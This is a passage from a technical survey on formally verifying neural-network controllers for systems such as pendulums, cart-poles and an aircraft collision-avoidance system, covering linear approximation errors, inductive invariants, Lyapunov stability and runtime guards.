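Errors of this size can change verdicts at the tighter thresholds. For example, if a policy always pushes left with full torque from the worst start, the original equations put the rod at 0.0149 after three steps, just inside the threshold of π/200 (0.0157). If the model adds 0.0045 to the velocity at every step, as it did in the printed runs, it puts the rod at 0.0163, just outside the threshold. The solver would report a failure that doesn't occur under the original equations.

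The problem is worse at a threshold of π/500, or about 0.0063 radians. If the network overestimates the sine by 0.006 around the upright position, the rod in the model balances 0.006 radians to the left of the true vertical, which is nearly the whole threshold. Over eight steps, the same error would shift the angle by about 0.010 radians if the policy did not correct it, because gravity amplifies the shift. A real policy reacts to the shift, so the actual figure may well be smaller, but there is no way to tell without the policy's weights.

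In this experiment the linear model seems to err on the side of caution, because it places the rod further to the right than it really is. So when the solver found no failure, the nonlinear pendulum probably meets the threshold too. However, the property limits the angle only on the right. A policy that always pushed left would meet every threshold from the fourth step until the rod had fallen over on the left. Akintunde and colleagues read the results as evidence that the verified policy can bring the rod close to vertical, but in their one-step experiment it hardly resisted a fall to the left. The multi-step experiment doesn't test whether the policy stops such a fall.

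### A pendulum policy with memory

A year later, in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) did test the left-hand side, with a different policy. This was a recurrent network with 16 hidden units that could only apply a torque of 1 to the left or right. They used the same initial states and approximated the environment in the same way as before, again without giving a figure for the error. The property now required the rod to be no more than a given angle to the left of vertical after n steps, with limits from π/10 down to π/70.

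The policy fails from an upright start at rest. It pushes left three times in a row, and the rod ends at an angle of −0.046, beyond the limit of π/70 (0.0449), with a velocity of −0.472. The original equations give −0.0464 and −0.4727, so the policy fails under them too, and the model error after three steps is hardly larger than rounding. Either the new sine network was more accurate, or its error happened to be small at the angles this run passes through.

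Continuing this run in the original equations shows how early the other limits could fail. If the policy keeps pushing left, the rod passes π/50 at step 4, π/30 at step 5 and π/10 at step 8. No other permitted start or sequence of torques reaches these angles sooner, so the property holds before those steps for every policy of this kind. The paper's solving times drop at exactly these steps. For π/10, with the faster of two encodings, the time falls from 31.93 seconds at seven steps to 0.69 seconds at eight. Solvers usually need less time to find one failing run than to rule out all of them, so the times suggest that this policy failed as early as any policy of this kind could.

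The model error could hardly have affected these verdicts. At the step where the verdict changes and the step before it, the rod is at least 0.016 radians from the limit in every case except the failure at π/70, where the margin is 0.0015 radians. However, a single simulation from the upright position would have shown this fault without a verifier.

### A guarantee for unlimited time

The 2019 paper assumes that the environment is linearly definable and says that others "can be linearly approximated to an arbitrary level of precision". Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) repeat this almost word for word in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, and Hosseini and colleagues make the same assumption in their 2025 study of temporal-logic properties. Like the universal approximation theorem, the assumption is about which models exist and doesn't establish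 how precise the model in use is. The 2025 paper gives no bound on the approximation error, and its appendices contain only an undecidability proof and a discussion of future research.

The 2025 paper also makes broader claims. In the cart-pole task, where a policy moves a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright, Hosseini and colleagues report that one policy is "guaranteed" to balance the pole indefinitely. The property as printed limits the pole's angle on one side only, so a pole that falls to the other side would also satisfy it, much as with the threshold in the 2018 experiment. The error may only be a missing absolute-value sign.

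They also verified policies for the pendulum and the lunar lander. Their reported times depend heavily on the number of steps searched. One search took 2.3 seconds at a depth of 1, and another took 183 seconds at a depth of 20. A guarantee for unlimited time needs an inductive invariant instead.

The 2023 paper describes a simple way to find an inductive invariant. The verifier takes the set C of all states that satisfy the property and computes every action the policy could choose after any sequence of observations from C. It then checks whether each of these actions, applied to any state in C, leads back into C. If so, C is an inductive invariant.

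The check covers a single step, so model errors have no time to build up, but it passes even if the model carries some state exactly to the edge of C. If the next state in the real system differs by even 0.004 in the wrong direction, it lies outside C, and the proof doesn't cover what happens from there. If the model overstates by a fraction of a percent how strongly the policy's push rights the pole, a pole at the edge of the set could move outwards in reality while staying put in the model. With a known bound on the error, the verifier could require every next state to lie at least that far inside C.

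Such a bound is harder to obtain for the cart-pole than for the pendulum, where only the sine needs replacing. The pole's acceleration combines its angle, its angular velocity and the force on the cart through products and a quotient. Approximating the sine and cosine separately would leave those products in place. In Gym's lunar lander, a physics engine computes the motion, so there is no short formula to compare the linear model with.

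### Environments that need no approximation

The same line of research includes two case studies whose environments fit linear constraints without approximation. The first, in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), is a game on a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid with two holes. The agent chooses a direction, but it may slide to the left or right instead because the ice is slippery. The game has only nine positions and three possible outcomes per move, so the constraints can reproduce its rules exactly. The verifier proved that the agent never falls into a hole within ten moves. It also found that the agent can't be sure of reaching the goal in any given number of moves up to ten. Because the model matches the rules exactly, both results hold for the game itself.

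The other case study concerns VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Nine ReLU networks choose the advice, one for each piece of advice the system may have given last. If h is the altitude of the intruder relative to the pilot's own aircraft, r the pilot's rate of climb and c the acceleration, which stays constant for one second, then

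h' = h − r − 0.5c

r' = r + c

These equations are exact for constant acceleration. The other two state variables are a countdown and the previous advice, so they cause no difficulty either.

The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends towards it. Akintunde and colleagues asked whether the vertical separation could fall to 100 feet or less. At a descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, the separation stays above 100 feet for all ten seconds they checked. At high descent rates, it falls to 100 feet or less for several seconds before the aircraft recovers.

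In one reported failing run at 22.5 feet per second, the system advises a climb each second and the pilot accelerates at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared. The separation shrinks from 129 feet to 110.5 after one second, 100.1 after two and 97.725 after three. The equations reproduce the final printed state to the last digit. At two seconds, the aircraft is only a tenth of a foot outside the unsafe zone. If the environment were approximated, a margin that small would be meaningless without a tight error bound. Here the main numerical error is the solver's tolerance, which is 0.000001 by default.

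Even so, the model simplifies the pilot's choices. For some advice, the pilot may choose any acceleration between a quarter and a third of g, but the model includes only the two ends of that range and its midpoint. Any failure found with these values is real, because a pilot could fly that way, but a proof of safety strictly covers only pilots who use those three values. As long as the advice stays the same, the two ends include the worst case, because accelerations in between lead to altitudes in between. However, the networks might give different advice at one of those intermediate altitudes, and the model would miss the resulting flight path.

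Including the ends of the range affects the result. If the model had allowed only the two stronger accelerations and the advice had been the same, the separation in the run above would never have dropped below 102 feet, and the verifier would have missed the failure. A model that leaves out behaviour like this is an under-approximation.

Some tools leave the environment model entirely to the user. The framework in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) has a small language for specifying which states may follow another. In one example script, every state variable rises by between 0 and 0.5 if the action is positive, and otherwise falls by between 0 and 0.5. Rules like these allow a range of next states, so they could serve as an over-approximation, but only for a system that obeys them.

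The pendulum does not obey this one. At θ = −0.5, gravity outweighs the full torque of 2 pushing the rod back to the right, and the velocity decreases by 0.06. The script would allow only next states in which the velocity stays the same or increases, so a verifier that relied on it would leave out the rod's fall.

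## What changes when the policy is linear too?

When the environment and the policy are both linear, the whole closed loop reduces to one matrix. Write the environment as x' = Ax + Bu, where x is the state and u the action, and the policy as u = Kx. Substituting the policy into the environment gives

x' = (A + BK)x

so the state after n steps is (A + BK)ⁿ times the initial state. No ReLU units remain, so a verifier needs no switches, and several properties that would require a solver for a network follow from standard algebra. For this reason, some researchers replace a trained network with something linear or piecewise linear and verify the replacement. The proof then concerns the replacement, and applying it to the network takes extra work.

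### One matrix for the whole loop

In the tangent model of the pendulum, the policy a = −10θ − 2v produces the loop

θ' = 0.9625θ + 0.035v

v' = −0.75θ + 0.7v

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state. The linear loop settles at upright from every start exactly when all of them have an absolute value below 1. Here both have an absolute value of 0.837, so deviations eventually shrink by about 16% per step. Without any torque, the larger eigenvalue is 1.213, so a small lean grows by about 21% per step. For the nonlinear pendulum, passing the same test guarantees only that the rod settles from starts close enough to upright.

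Powers of the matrix give the reachable sets. The pendulum's safety property from the first section allows starting angles up to 0.05 and starting velocities up to 0.1, so the largest angle after one step is 0.9625 × 0.05 + 0.035 × 0.1 = 0.0516. The same sum, with entries from higher powers of the matrix, gives the exact largest angle at each later step. None exceeds 0.0516, which is far below the limit of 0.5.

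A single matrix equation extends this to unlimited time. Let M = A + BK, and look for a symmetric matrix P with

MᵀPM − P = −I

where I is the identity matrix. For the pendulum this amounts to three linear equations with three unknowns, and the solution defines the quantity

V = 30.7θ² − 0.17θv + 2.03v²

which falls by θ² + v² at every step. V is a Lyapunov function, meaning that it is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing along a run. In the starting box V is at most 0.098, so the state stays forever in the ellipse V ≤ 0.098. In that ellipse the angle is below 0.057 and the torque below 0.72. The ellipse is therefore an inductive invariant, and the torque limit of 2 never comes into play.

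### Hitting a target over unlimited time

It can still be very hard to decide whether a linear loop ever enters a given target set. If the loop is stable and the target is some distance from the equilibrium, checking finitely many steps is enough, because the state eventually stays closer to the equilibrium than any point in the target. This argument fails if the target touches the equilibrium or if the state doesn't converge to the equilibrium.

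For example, suppose someone releases the rod at rest at 0.05 radians and wants to know whether it is ever exactly upright at one of the time steps. In the loop above, the angles satisfy

θₙ₊₂ = 1.6625θₙ₊₁ − 0.7θₙ

so the question is whether this sequence contains a zero. This is a case of the Skolem problem, which concerns sequences where each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous k terms. The number k is the order of the sequence, and a loop with k state variables produces sequences of order at most k. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2018) gives order 4 as the limit of what mathematicians can decide, and according to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026), order 5 is still open. Existing methods therefore cover the four variables of a cart-pole, but nobody has a method that is guaranteed to work for the twelve variables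 of a full quadrotor model.

Targets such as "angle at least 0.5" lead to the related Positivity problem, which asks whether a sequence ever becomes negative. *Verification of Linear Dynamical Systems via O-Minimality of the Real Numbers* (2024) notes that this problem includes the Skolem problem as a special case. However, it is decidable whether all starting states in some small ball around the given one avoid the target. This variant is closer to engineering practice, since nobody measures a starting state exactly and a proof without such a margin would have little practical value.

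Reachability over unlimited time is undecidable with a ReLU network in the loop. With a linear policy, researchers have neither found a general algorithm nor proved that none exists. In *Multiple Reachability in Linear Dynamical Systems*, Karimov, Kelmendi and colleagues (2024) show that a harder question is undecidable, even with only ten state variables. The question is whether some starting state in a given set leads to at least nine visits to a plane.

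### Why train a network first?

Linear policies are easy to analyse, but common learning algorithms can struggle to find good ones. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a linear policy for a pendulum with a tight limit on the action. Reinforcement learning and random search both failed, despite much tuning. When they trained a network first and searched for a linear policy that imitated it, they quickly found one that worked. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, cite the view that networks do well because they are easier to train than simpler models that could represent the same behaviour.

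The program VIPER turns a network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in an action. VIPER lets the current tree control the system, records the states it visits, labels each with the network's action, and trains the next tree on all the data collected so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score, while the same method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

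The tree is also much easier to analyse. Bastani and colleagues measured how far they could change a Pong state before the chosen action changed. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, the verifier Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

Proofs about a linear substitute for the network don't show whether the original network behaves like the substitute, or whether the nonlinear environment behaves like the linear model. Answering one of these questions doesn't help answer the other.

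VIPER's experiment on a simplified version of Pong separates the question about the network from the question about the environment model, because the model needs no approximation. The ball moves in straight lines and bounces perfectly off the sides of a box, so the transition function is piecewise linear. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom where the paddle isn't. The network and a tree with 31 nodes both survived all 250 steps in every test game. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. The solver found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball.

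The original network didn't have this fault. Bastani and colleagues either repaired the tree by adding one comparison or lengthened the paddle, and in both cases proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. These proofs don't cover the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it fails from other starting states.

An engineer can make a proof about a linear substitute for the network apply to the deployed system in three ways: by deploying the substitute instead of the network, by using it to guard the network, or by proving a bound on the difference between the two.

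### Deploying the substitute

If the substitute policy controls the system, only the environment model can still invalidate the proof. In VIPER's cart-pole experiments, a decision tree with a single comparison and two possible actions achieved the same perfect reward as the network. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the pole never tips too far when all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero. They replaced the transition function with a linear approximation and unlimited time with ten steps, a twentieth of a 200-step episode. The solver confirmed the property in 1.5 seconds. They justify the linear model as accurate while the pole's angle is small, but they don't bound the error. Piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on the transition function would fix this, and they suggest these as future work.

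They also tried to prove that the cart-pole settles at its goal. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, since the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore extracted a new tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, from a conventional optimal controller, so this proof involved no network. They computed a quadratic Lyapunov function from the linear approximation and checked that it also decreases under a more accurate degree-5 polynomial model. The resulting region of attraction includes all states in which every variable is within 0.03 of zero. The guarantee applies to the polynomial model, and they again gave no bound on that model's error.

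Bastani and colleagues take the region of attraction of one leaf's formula and keep the part that the tree assigns to that leaf, but a run that starts there can cross into another leaf, where a different formula applies. In the pendulum loop, a rod at θ = 0.05 with v = 0.1 moves to θ = 0.0516, so it would cross if the leaf ended at θ = 0.051. It would be safer to use the largest ellipse {V ≤ c} that fits inside the leaf.

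Other researchers avoid extraction by making the policy easy to verify from the start. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls a verifier during training. Its algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in both directions, computes the reachable set for each version, and moves the parameters so that the set lies further from the unsafe states and closer to the goal. The paper treats linear systems with linear policies separately, because multiplying the polygon of reachable states at one step by A + BK gives the exact polygon for the next.

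One test of this case used a car following another that drives at a speed of 40. The following car starts at a distance of 122 to 124 with a speed between 48 and 52. It must not come closer than 120, and it must reach a distance between 145 and 155 with a speed within 0.5 of 40. The algorithm found a verified linear policy after about 60 updates, while a small network trained by a standard method (DDPG) needed over 13,000. The linear policy lost no performance on this task, succeeding in 100% of simulations against 99.8% for the network. The verifier's over-approximation grew out of control after about ten steps when applied to the network, so it could not determine whether the network was safe.

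One of the policies Wang and colleagues print is u = 0.659 × distance − 2.377 × speed, where u is the acceleration command. Repeating the calculation from the worst corner of the starting range gives a closest distance of 120.5 at the sampled times, so the policy is safe in the model. But the car's distance settles at 156.4, outside the goal. Wang and colleagues only require the car to reach the goal at some point. From the middle of the starting range, it enters the goal after about 111 steps and stays for less than a second. Their stated horizon is 50 steps, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

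*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) describes a network whose policy is linear within each box of a divided state space. The network receives only the borders of the current box and outputs the coefficients of a linear formula, which is then used to compute the action from the exact state. After training, Tian and colleagues extract one formula per box and discard the network. The formulas reproduce its decisions exactly, so verification does not need to analyse the network.

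They also keep the nonlinear equations of the environment and use Flow*, a tool that over-approximates the set of reachable states. Rewards were comparable to those of ordinary networks, and training took 6% to 30% longer on the four tasks for which they report times. Verification was up to 438 times faster and succeeded on all 26 test cases, while the better of the two competing tools succeeded on 20. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, they verified 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while both competing tools had completed only two steps after two hours. The comparison is between different policies, which may steer the system along different paths.

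The quadrotor needed one box, so its verified policy is a single linear formula. Halving the range of every variable would have produced 4,096 boxes. The cart-pole needed 16 boxes, the number produced by halving the range of each of its four variables.

### Using the substitute as a guard

Zhu and colleagues keep the network in control and let a simple verified program override it when necessary. For the pendulum, the program computes the action a = k₁ × angle + k₂ × velocity. A random search looks for coefficients that keep the program's actions close to the network's, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states. One search returned k₁ = −12.05 and k₂ = −5.87.

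Next, a solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive on all unsafe states, is zero or negative on all initial states, and never increases from one step to the next under the program. The states with E ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the algorithm halves the range of initial states until the solver finds one, then searches for another formula to cover the remaining initial states. For a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright, the final program had three linear formulas, each with its own region.

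While the system runs, a guard (Zhu and colleagues call it a shield) uses the environment model to predict the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the guard allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the program's action, which has been proved to keep the state inside. Safety therefore doesn't depend on how closely the network matches the program.

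Zhu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each task. The table shows how often the network failed on its own, how often the guard intervened, and the average number of steps the system took to settle.

| Task | Failures of the network alone | Interventions | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
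| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The guard prevented every failure. Deploying the program alone would have been just as safe in the model, but the cart-pole would have taken almost three times as long to settle. The guard increased computing time by 3% to 10% on most tasks and by 21% on the oscillator.

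All of this depends on the environment model, which underlies both the proof of the invariant and every prediction the guard makes. Zhu and colleagues replace terms such as the sine with polynomials and advance the state by Euler integration. As with the invariants of Hosseini and Lomuscio, even a small model error can let the system leave the invariant, where the program has no guarantee either. The proof allows for a bounded disturbance, which could cover this error, but Zhu and colleagues estimate the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to data, and the estimate can be too small.

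### Bounding the difference

One can also leave the network in sole control and prove that it stays close enough to a linear policy. Suppose a verifier has shown that a network's torque differs from −10θ − 2v by at most 0.2 for all angles within 0.1 radians of upright and all velocities within 0.25 of zero. The difference acts like an unpredictable push that changes the rod's velocity by at most 0.03 per step. The loop damps each push, so in the tangent model all the pushes together can shift the angle by at most 0.041 radians, however long the loop runs. From the same starting box as before, the angle then never exceeds 0.0516 + 0.041, or about 0.093 radians. The velocity also stays within 0.25 of zero, so the rod never leaves the region where the verifier's bound holds.

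Schwan, Jones and Kuhn turn this idea into a general test in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022). Their baseline is a predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem every time it acts. Solving these problems is slow, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller. For a linear environment and a quadratic cost, the baseline is piecewise linear, so a MILP can include both policies and compute the exact largest difference between their actions. If the baseline tolerates disturbances of that size, the system under the network's control converges to a small set around the equilibrium.

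Inside that set, a linear policy u = Kx takes over. The switch is necessary because a small constant difference can keep the system away from its equilibrium forever. In the pendulum example, a constant excess torque of 0.2 would leave the rod resting 0.04 radians from upright. Schwan and colleagues propose a second test, which checks directly that the baseline's planned cost decreases at every step under the network. They report that it accepts more networks but takes more computation. Both tests assume that the environment is exactly x' = Ax + Bu, so neither accounts for model error.

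A single linear policy may match the network poorly over the whole state space. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak therefore fit a separate linear model of the controller in each of 16,384 cells (*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, 2024). They add an error set to each model, an interval that should contain every difference between the model's output and the network's. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. They keep the nonlinear equations of motion, but a second network generates the images, so the proof also depends on those images resembling what a real camera would record.

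The study aimed to analyse a controller that acts continuously. Methods that analyse one control step at a time accumulate errors, and one such method could prove 90% of cells safe at one action per second but none at a hundred. With local linear models and continuous control, the study found that the aircraft would stay on the runway starting from 84% of cells.

This figure is only as reliable as the error sets, which ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated by comparing each linear model with the network at sample points. They then used two leading verification tools to try to prove that the intervals contain every difference between the linear model and the network. For about 80% of cells the tools returned no result, though one had a time limit of 12 hours. Most of the remaining intervals were correct, but in a few cells the tools found differences about 5% larger than the interval allowed.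 After widening all the intervals by 10%, they obtained a safe share of 83%, but most of the widened intervals remained unproven.

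## When does stability in the linear model imply stability in the nonlinear system?

If the linear loop settles at its equilibrium, the nonlinear loop normally does too, provided it starts close enough. Aleksandr Lyapunov proved this in 1892, but his theorem doesn't determine how close it must start. For the pendulum with the policy a = −10θ − 2v, the linear loop recovers from any angle, but the nonlinear loop with the torque limit cannot recover a rod released at rest beyond 0.412 radians. A proof of recovery from a definite region has to include the nonlinear terms and the torque limit.

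### Lyapunov's indirect method

An equilibrium is locally stable if every run that starts near enough to it stays near it and converges to it. Lyapunov's indirect method tests this with the eigenvalues of the tangent model. If all of them have an absolute value below 1, the nonlinear equilibrium is locally stable. If any is above 1, it is unstable. If the largest is exactly 1, the tangent model doesn't settle the question. (In continuous time, the test uses the sign of the real parts instead, and *Human Operator Modeling and Lie-Derivative Based Control* (2009) states both halves in that form.)

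The undecided case can occur in the pendulum. The policy a = −5θ − 2v cancels gravity exactly in the tangent model, whose eigenvalues are then 1 and 0.7, so a rod at rest at 0.1 radians stays there. Gravity is slightly weaker in the original equations, so the rod creeps back towards upright, taking about six minutes to halve its angle. In other systems, the terms that the tangent model neglects push the state away. *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps* (Simpson, 2016) gives the example x' = x − x³, which converges to zero from nearby starts. The rule x' = x + x³ has the same tangent model, x' = x, but its cubic term moves the state away from zero.

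The proof of the stable case, as *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (2018) sets it out, applies the linear loop's Lyapunov function to the nonlinear loop. Write the nonlinear loop as x' = Mx + r(x), where M is the matrix of the tangent loop and r(x) is the remainder, everything the tangent leaves out. The linear loop's function is V(x) = xᵀPx, with P from the matrix equation in the previous section, and it falls by |x|² per step. In the nonlinear loop the change is

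V(x') − V(x) = −|x|² + 2r(x)ᵀPMx + r(x)ᵀPr(x)

Suppose the remainder is at most γ|x|. The last two terms then add up to at most (2‖PM‖γ + ‖P‖γ²)|x|², where ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch a vector. The remainder shrinks faster than x, so γ can be made as small as needed by staying close enough to the equilibrium. The first term therefore outweighs the other two in some ball around the equilibrium, and V always falls there. A run could still leave the ball while V is falling, so the proof uses a set of the form V ≤ c that fits inside the ball. Every run that starts in this set stays in it and converges to the equilibrium.

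For the pendulum with the policy a = −10θ − 2v and no torque limit, γ is about 0.125θ². The inequality requires γ to be below 0.0167, which holds for angles up to 0.365 radians. This estimate is crude because it allows the remainder to point in any direction, whereas the sine's remainder only ever weakens gravity. If one keeps the remainder's actual direction, V falls for all angles up to about 2.1 radians. In this sense, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) can claim that linearisation gives a conservative bound on the region from which the system recovers, although the eigenvalues alone do not give such a bound.

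The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which David Grobman and Philip Hartman proved independently around 1960, applies when M is invertible and has no eigenvalue of absolute value exactly 1. Near the equilibrium, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates then turns every run of the nonlinear loop into a run of the tangent model. The two therefore have the same local pattern of runs, even if the equilibrium is unstable. Without any torque, for example, the pendulum's eigenvalues are 1.213 and 0.824. In the tangent model, a rod that starts at θ = 0.1 with v = −0.427 climbs ever more slowly and comes to rest upright, while a slightly slower rod falls back and a slightly faster one passes over the top. By the theorem, the original pendulum also has starts from which it comes to rest upright, but they lie on a curve, whereas those in the tangent model lie on a straight line.

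This theorem is of little use to a verifier because the change of coordinates can distort distances. A run that stays within 0.1 radians in the tangent model may correspond to a run of the nonlinear system that exceeds that limit. Like Lyapunov's theorem, it also doesn't specify the size of the neighbourhood.

### The torque limit

The loop of the tangent model under a = −10θ − 2v has eigenvalues of modulus 0.84. From rest at θ = 0.5 the angle in this model shrinks to 0.015 within 18 steps. But the policy asks for a torque of −5 at the start and the motor can only deliver −2. Under the original equations the first velocity is

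v' = 0.75 sin 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.06

so the rod moves away from upright. At step 18, after 0.9 seconds, it has fallen past the horizontal. Anyone who read the eigenvalues as a proof of recovery from 0.5 radians would have a false proof.

Lyapunov's theorem still holds here, since the nonlinear pendulum does settle from small angles. Clipping the torque has no effect near upright, so the linear model there does not include it, and the eigenvalues would be the same for any torque limit above zero. With a limit of 0.02 instead of 2, the rod could recover from rest only within 0.004 radians of upright, but the linear model would still pass the eigenvalue test by the same margin.

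Keeping the torque limit and replacing only sin θ by θ produces the opposite mistake. In that model, full torque can hold the rod only out to 0.400 radians, compared with 0.412 in the original equations. A verifier would therefore raise a false alarm for the first section's example of a rod at 0.405 radians. Replacing the sine moved the threshold by only 0.012 radians, while leaving out the torque limit removed it, even though a MILP could have represented the limit exactly.

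Trained policies can also be stable near an equilibrium but fail to recover from further away. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, trained networks to imitate an optimal policy for a fluid-like system with 64 state variables. They tested local stability by calculating the eigenvalues of each closed loop, linearised at its equilibrium, then simulated 100 runs from the edge of the region covered by the training data. Ordinary networks had to be very accurate to pass the eigenvalue test, and some very accurate ones still failed to stabilise the system in simulation.

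An earlier design, QRnet, builds the solution of the linearised problem into the network. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues report that these networks were locally stable even when trained on little data, but that two of them failed in simulation, while all the networks of two newer designs succeeded. The newer designs add a linear term from the same solution and subtract the network's output at the target state, so that the target is always an equilibrium. Without this correction, the system can settle slightly away from the target, and the eigenvalue test is then done at the wrong point.

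Stability does not guarantee safety from a given set of starting states, because a run can leave the safe region before it settles. For example, a rod that starts upright with a velocity of 0.6 settles under a = −10θ − 2v, but its angle first rises to 0.049 radians, so the loop would be stable but unsafe if the safety limit were 0.04. A loop can also be safe without being stable. The cart-pole network from which VIPER extracted a decision tree kept the pole up in every test, although the system did not settle anywhere.

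### When the policy has a kink at the equilibrium

The indirect method requires the policy to have a tangent at the equilibrium. A smooth network always has one. A ReLU network has one if none of its kinks passes through the equilibrium, because the policy is then a single affine function nearby. But if a ReLU network has no constant terms, every kink of its first layer passes through the equilibrium. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, trained a pendulum policy with all its constant terms at zero so that upright would be an equilibrium. Their policy still had a tangent there because its network used the smooth function tanh.

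Near a kink the loop follows one matrix on one side of a line and another matrix on the other. One might expect it to be stable if both matrices pass the eigenvalue test, but this is false. Consider

xₙ₊₁ = −1.85xₙ − 0.9xₙ₋₁ if xₙ is zero or positive

xₙ₊₁ = −0.6xₙ − 0.9xₙ₋₁ if xₙ is negative

Each rule by itself has eigenvalues of modulus 0.95 and converges to zero. Together, starting from −1 and 0.2, they produce 0.53, −1.16, 0.22, 0.64, −1.38 and so on, and the swings keep growing. In the pendulum's tangent model, a policy that multiplies the angle by −505 on the right and by about −338 on the left, with −0.67v added on both sides, would give this sequence of angles. No sensible balancing policy pushes that hard, but the example shows that checking each side separately is not enough to prove stability.

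The check should cover the piecewise-linear loop as a whole. Simpson proves that if this loop brings every nearby starting state to the equilibrium, the nonlinear loop is also locally stable. Suppose the piecewise-linear loop shrinks every nearby state to at most a quarter of its size within N steps. Close enough to the equilibrium, the two loops differ over those N steps by less than another quarter of the state's initial size. The nonlinear loop therefore at least halves the state's size every N steps.

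Simpson conjectured the corresponding statement for instability but could not prove it. He also found unstable loops that converge from almost every starting point, so simulations from random starting points would not reveal the instability.

### Certifying a region with quadratic constraints

The set of all starts from which a loop settles at an equilibrium is its region of attraction. Calculating it exactly is rarely possible, so researchers look for a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it. The Lyapunov function of the linear loop is a natural first candidate. For the pendulum it was

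V = 30.7θ² − 0.17θv + 2.03v²

Throughout the ellipse V ≤ 0.757, the policy's torque stays within the limit of 2 and the angle stays below 0.16 radians. At these angles, the difference between the sine and its linear approximation is far too small to stop V from decreasing. Every run that starts in the ellipse therefore settles upright under the original nonlinear equations, even with the torque limit. For a rod starting at rest, this proves recovery from angles up to 0.157 radians, well under half the largest angle from which it actually recovers.

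A larger region has to include states at which the motor reaches its limit of 2. If the policy's command is at most 2.78, the motor delivers between 72% and 100% of it. A bound like this, which keeps a function between two straight lines through the origin, is called a sector bound. V falls for every fraction in that range, so the whole of the larger ellipse V ≤ 1.46 belongs to the region of attraction. The largest angle from which the system is proven to recover, starting at rest, rises to 0.218. The same calculation covers a kinked policy. If two ReLUs make the push to one side three quarters as strong as the push to the other, the fraction stays within the range, and the single function V proves the loop locally stable.

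Yin and colleagues automate this reasoning for whole networks. They write each sector bound as a quadratic inequality and combine the inequalities with adjustable weights, as *Reach-SDP* does, but they also require V to fall. The semidefinite program searches for the weights and a V that gives a large ellipse, and the result holds for all time.

Their pendulum has different parameters, a torque limit of 0.7 newton metres and a policy with two hidden layers of 32 units. They keep the sine by treating θ − sin θ as one more uncertain term, which lies between 0 and 0.087θ as long as the angle is within 0.73 radians. The bounds on the network and the motor also hold only locally, so the program requires the ellipse to fit inside the region where all the bounds hold. At full torque, this motor could hold the rod at rest out to about 1.26 radians, which is outside any ellipse confined to 0.73 radians.

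Tighter constraints on the network's units allow a larger proven region. For a lane-keeping car, Yin and colleagues first used only sector bounds, then added inequalities that relate each unit's output at one step to its output at the next. The volume of the proven region grew by a factor of about 1.85, judging by the determinants they report. The added inequalities also make the optimisation problem larger, since each unit adds a variable to the Lyapunov function.

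### Sums of squares

An ellipse may fit the true region badly, and quadratic inequalities describe curved functions only roughly. Sum-of-squares programming allows polynomials of higher degree. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but writing it as a sum of squares is enough to prove it, and a semidefinite program can search for such a sum. Some polynomials that are never negative cannot be written this way, and for those the method gives no answer.

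Take x' = 0.5x + x³ with V = x². The fall of V in one step is

x² − (0.5x + x³)² = (0.5 − x²)(1.5x² + x⁴)

The second factor is a sum of squares, so V falls whenever x² is below 0.5 and x is not zero. The loop therefore settles from every starting point between −0.707 and 0.707. In this example, that interval is the exact region of attraction, because 0.707 is an equilibrium. In realistic problems, the solver has to find the second factor, and often V as well.

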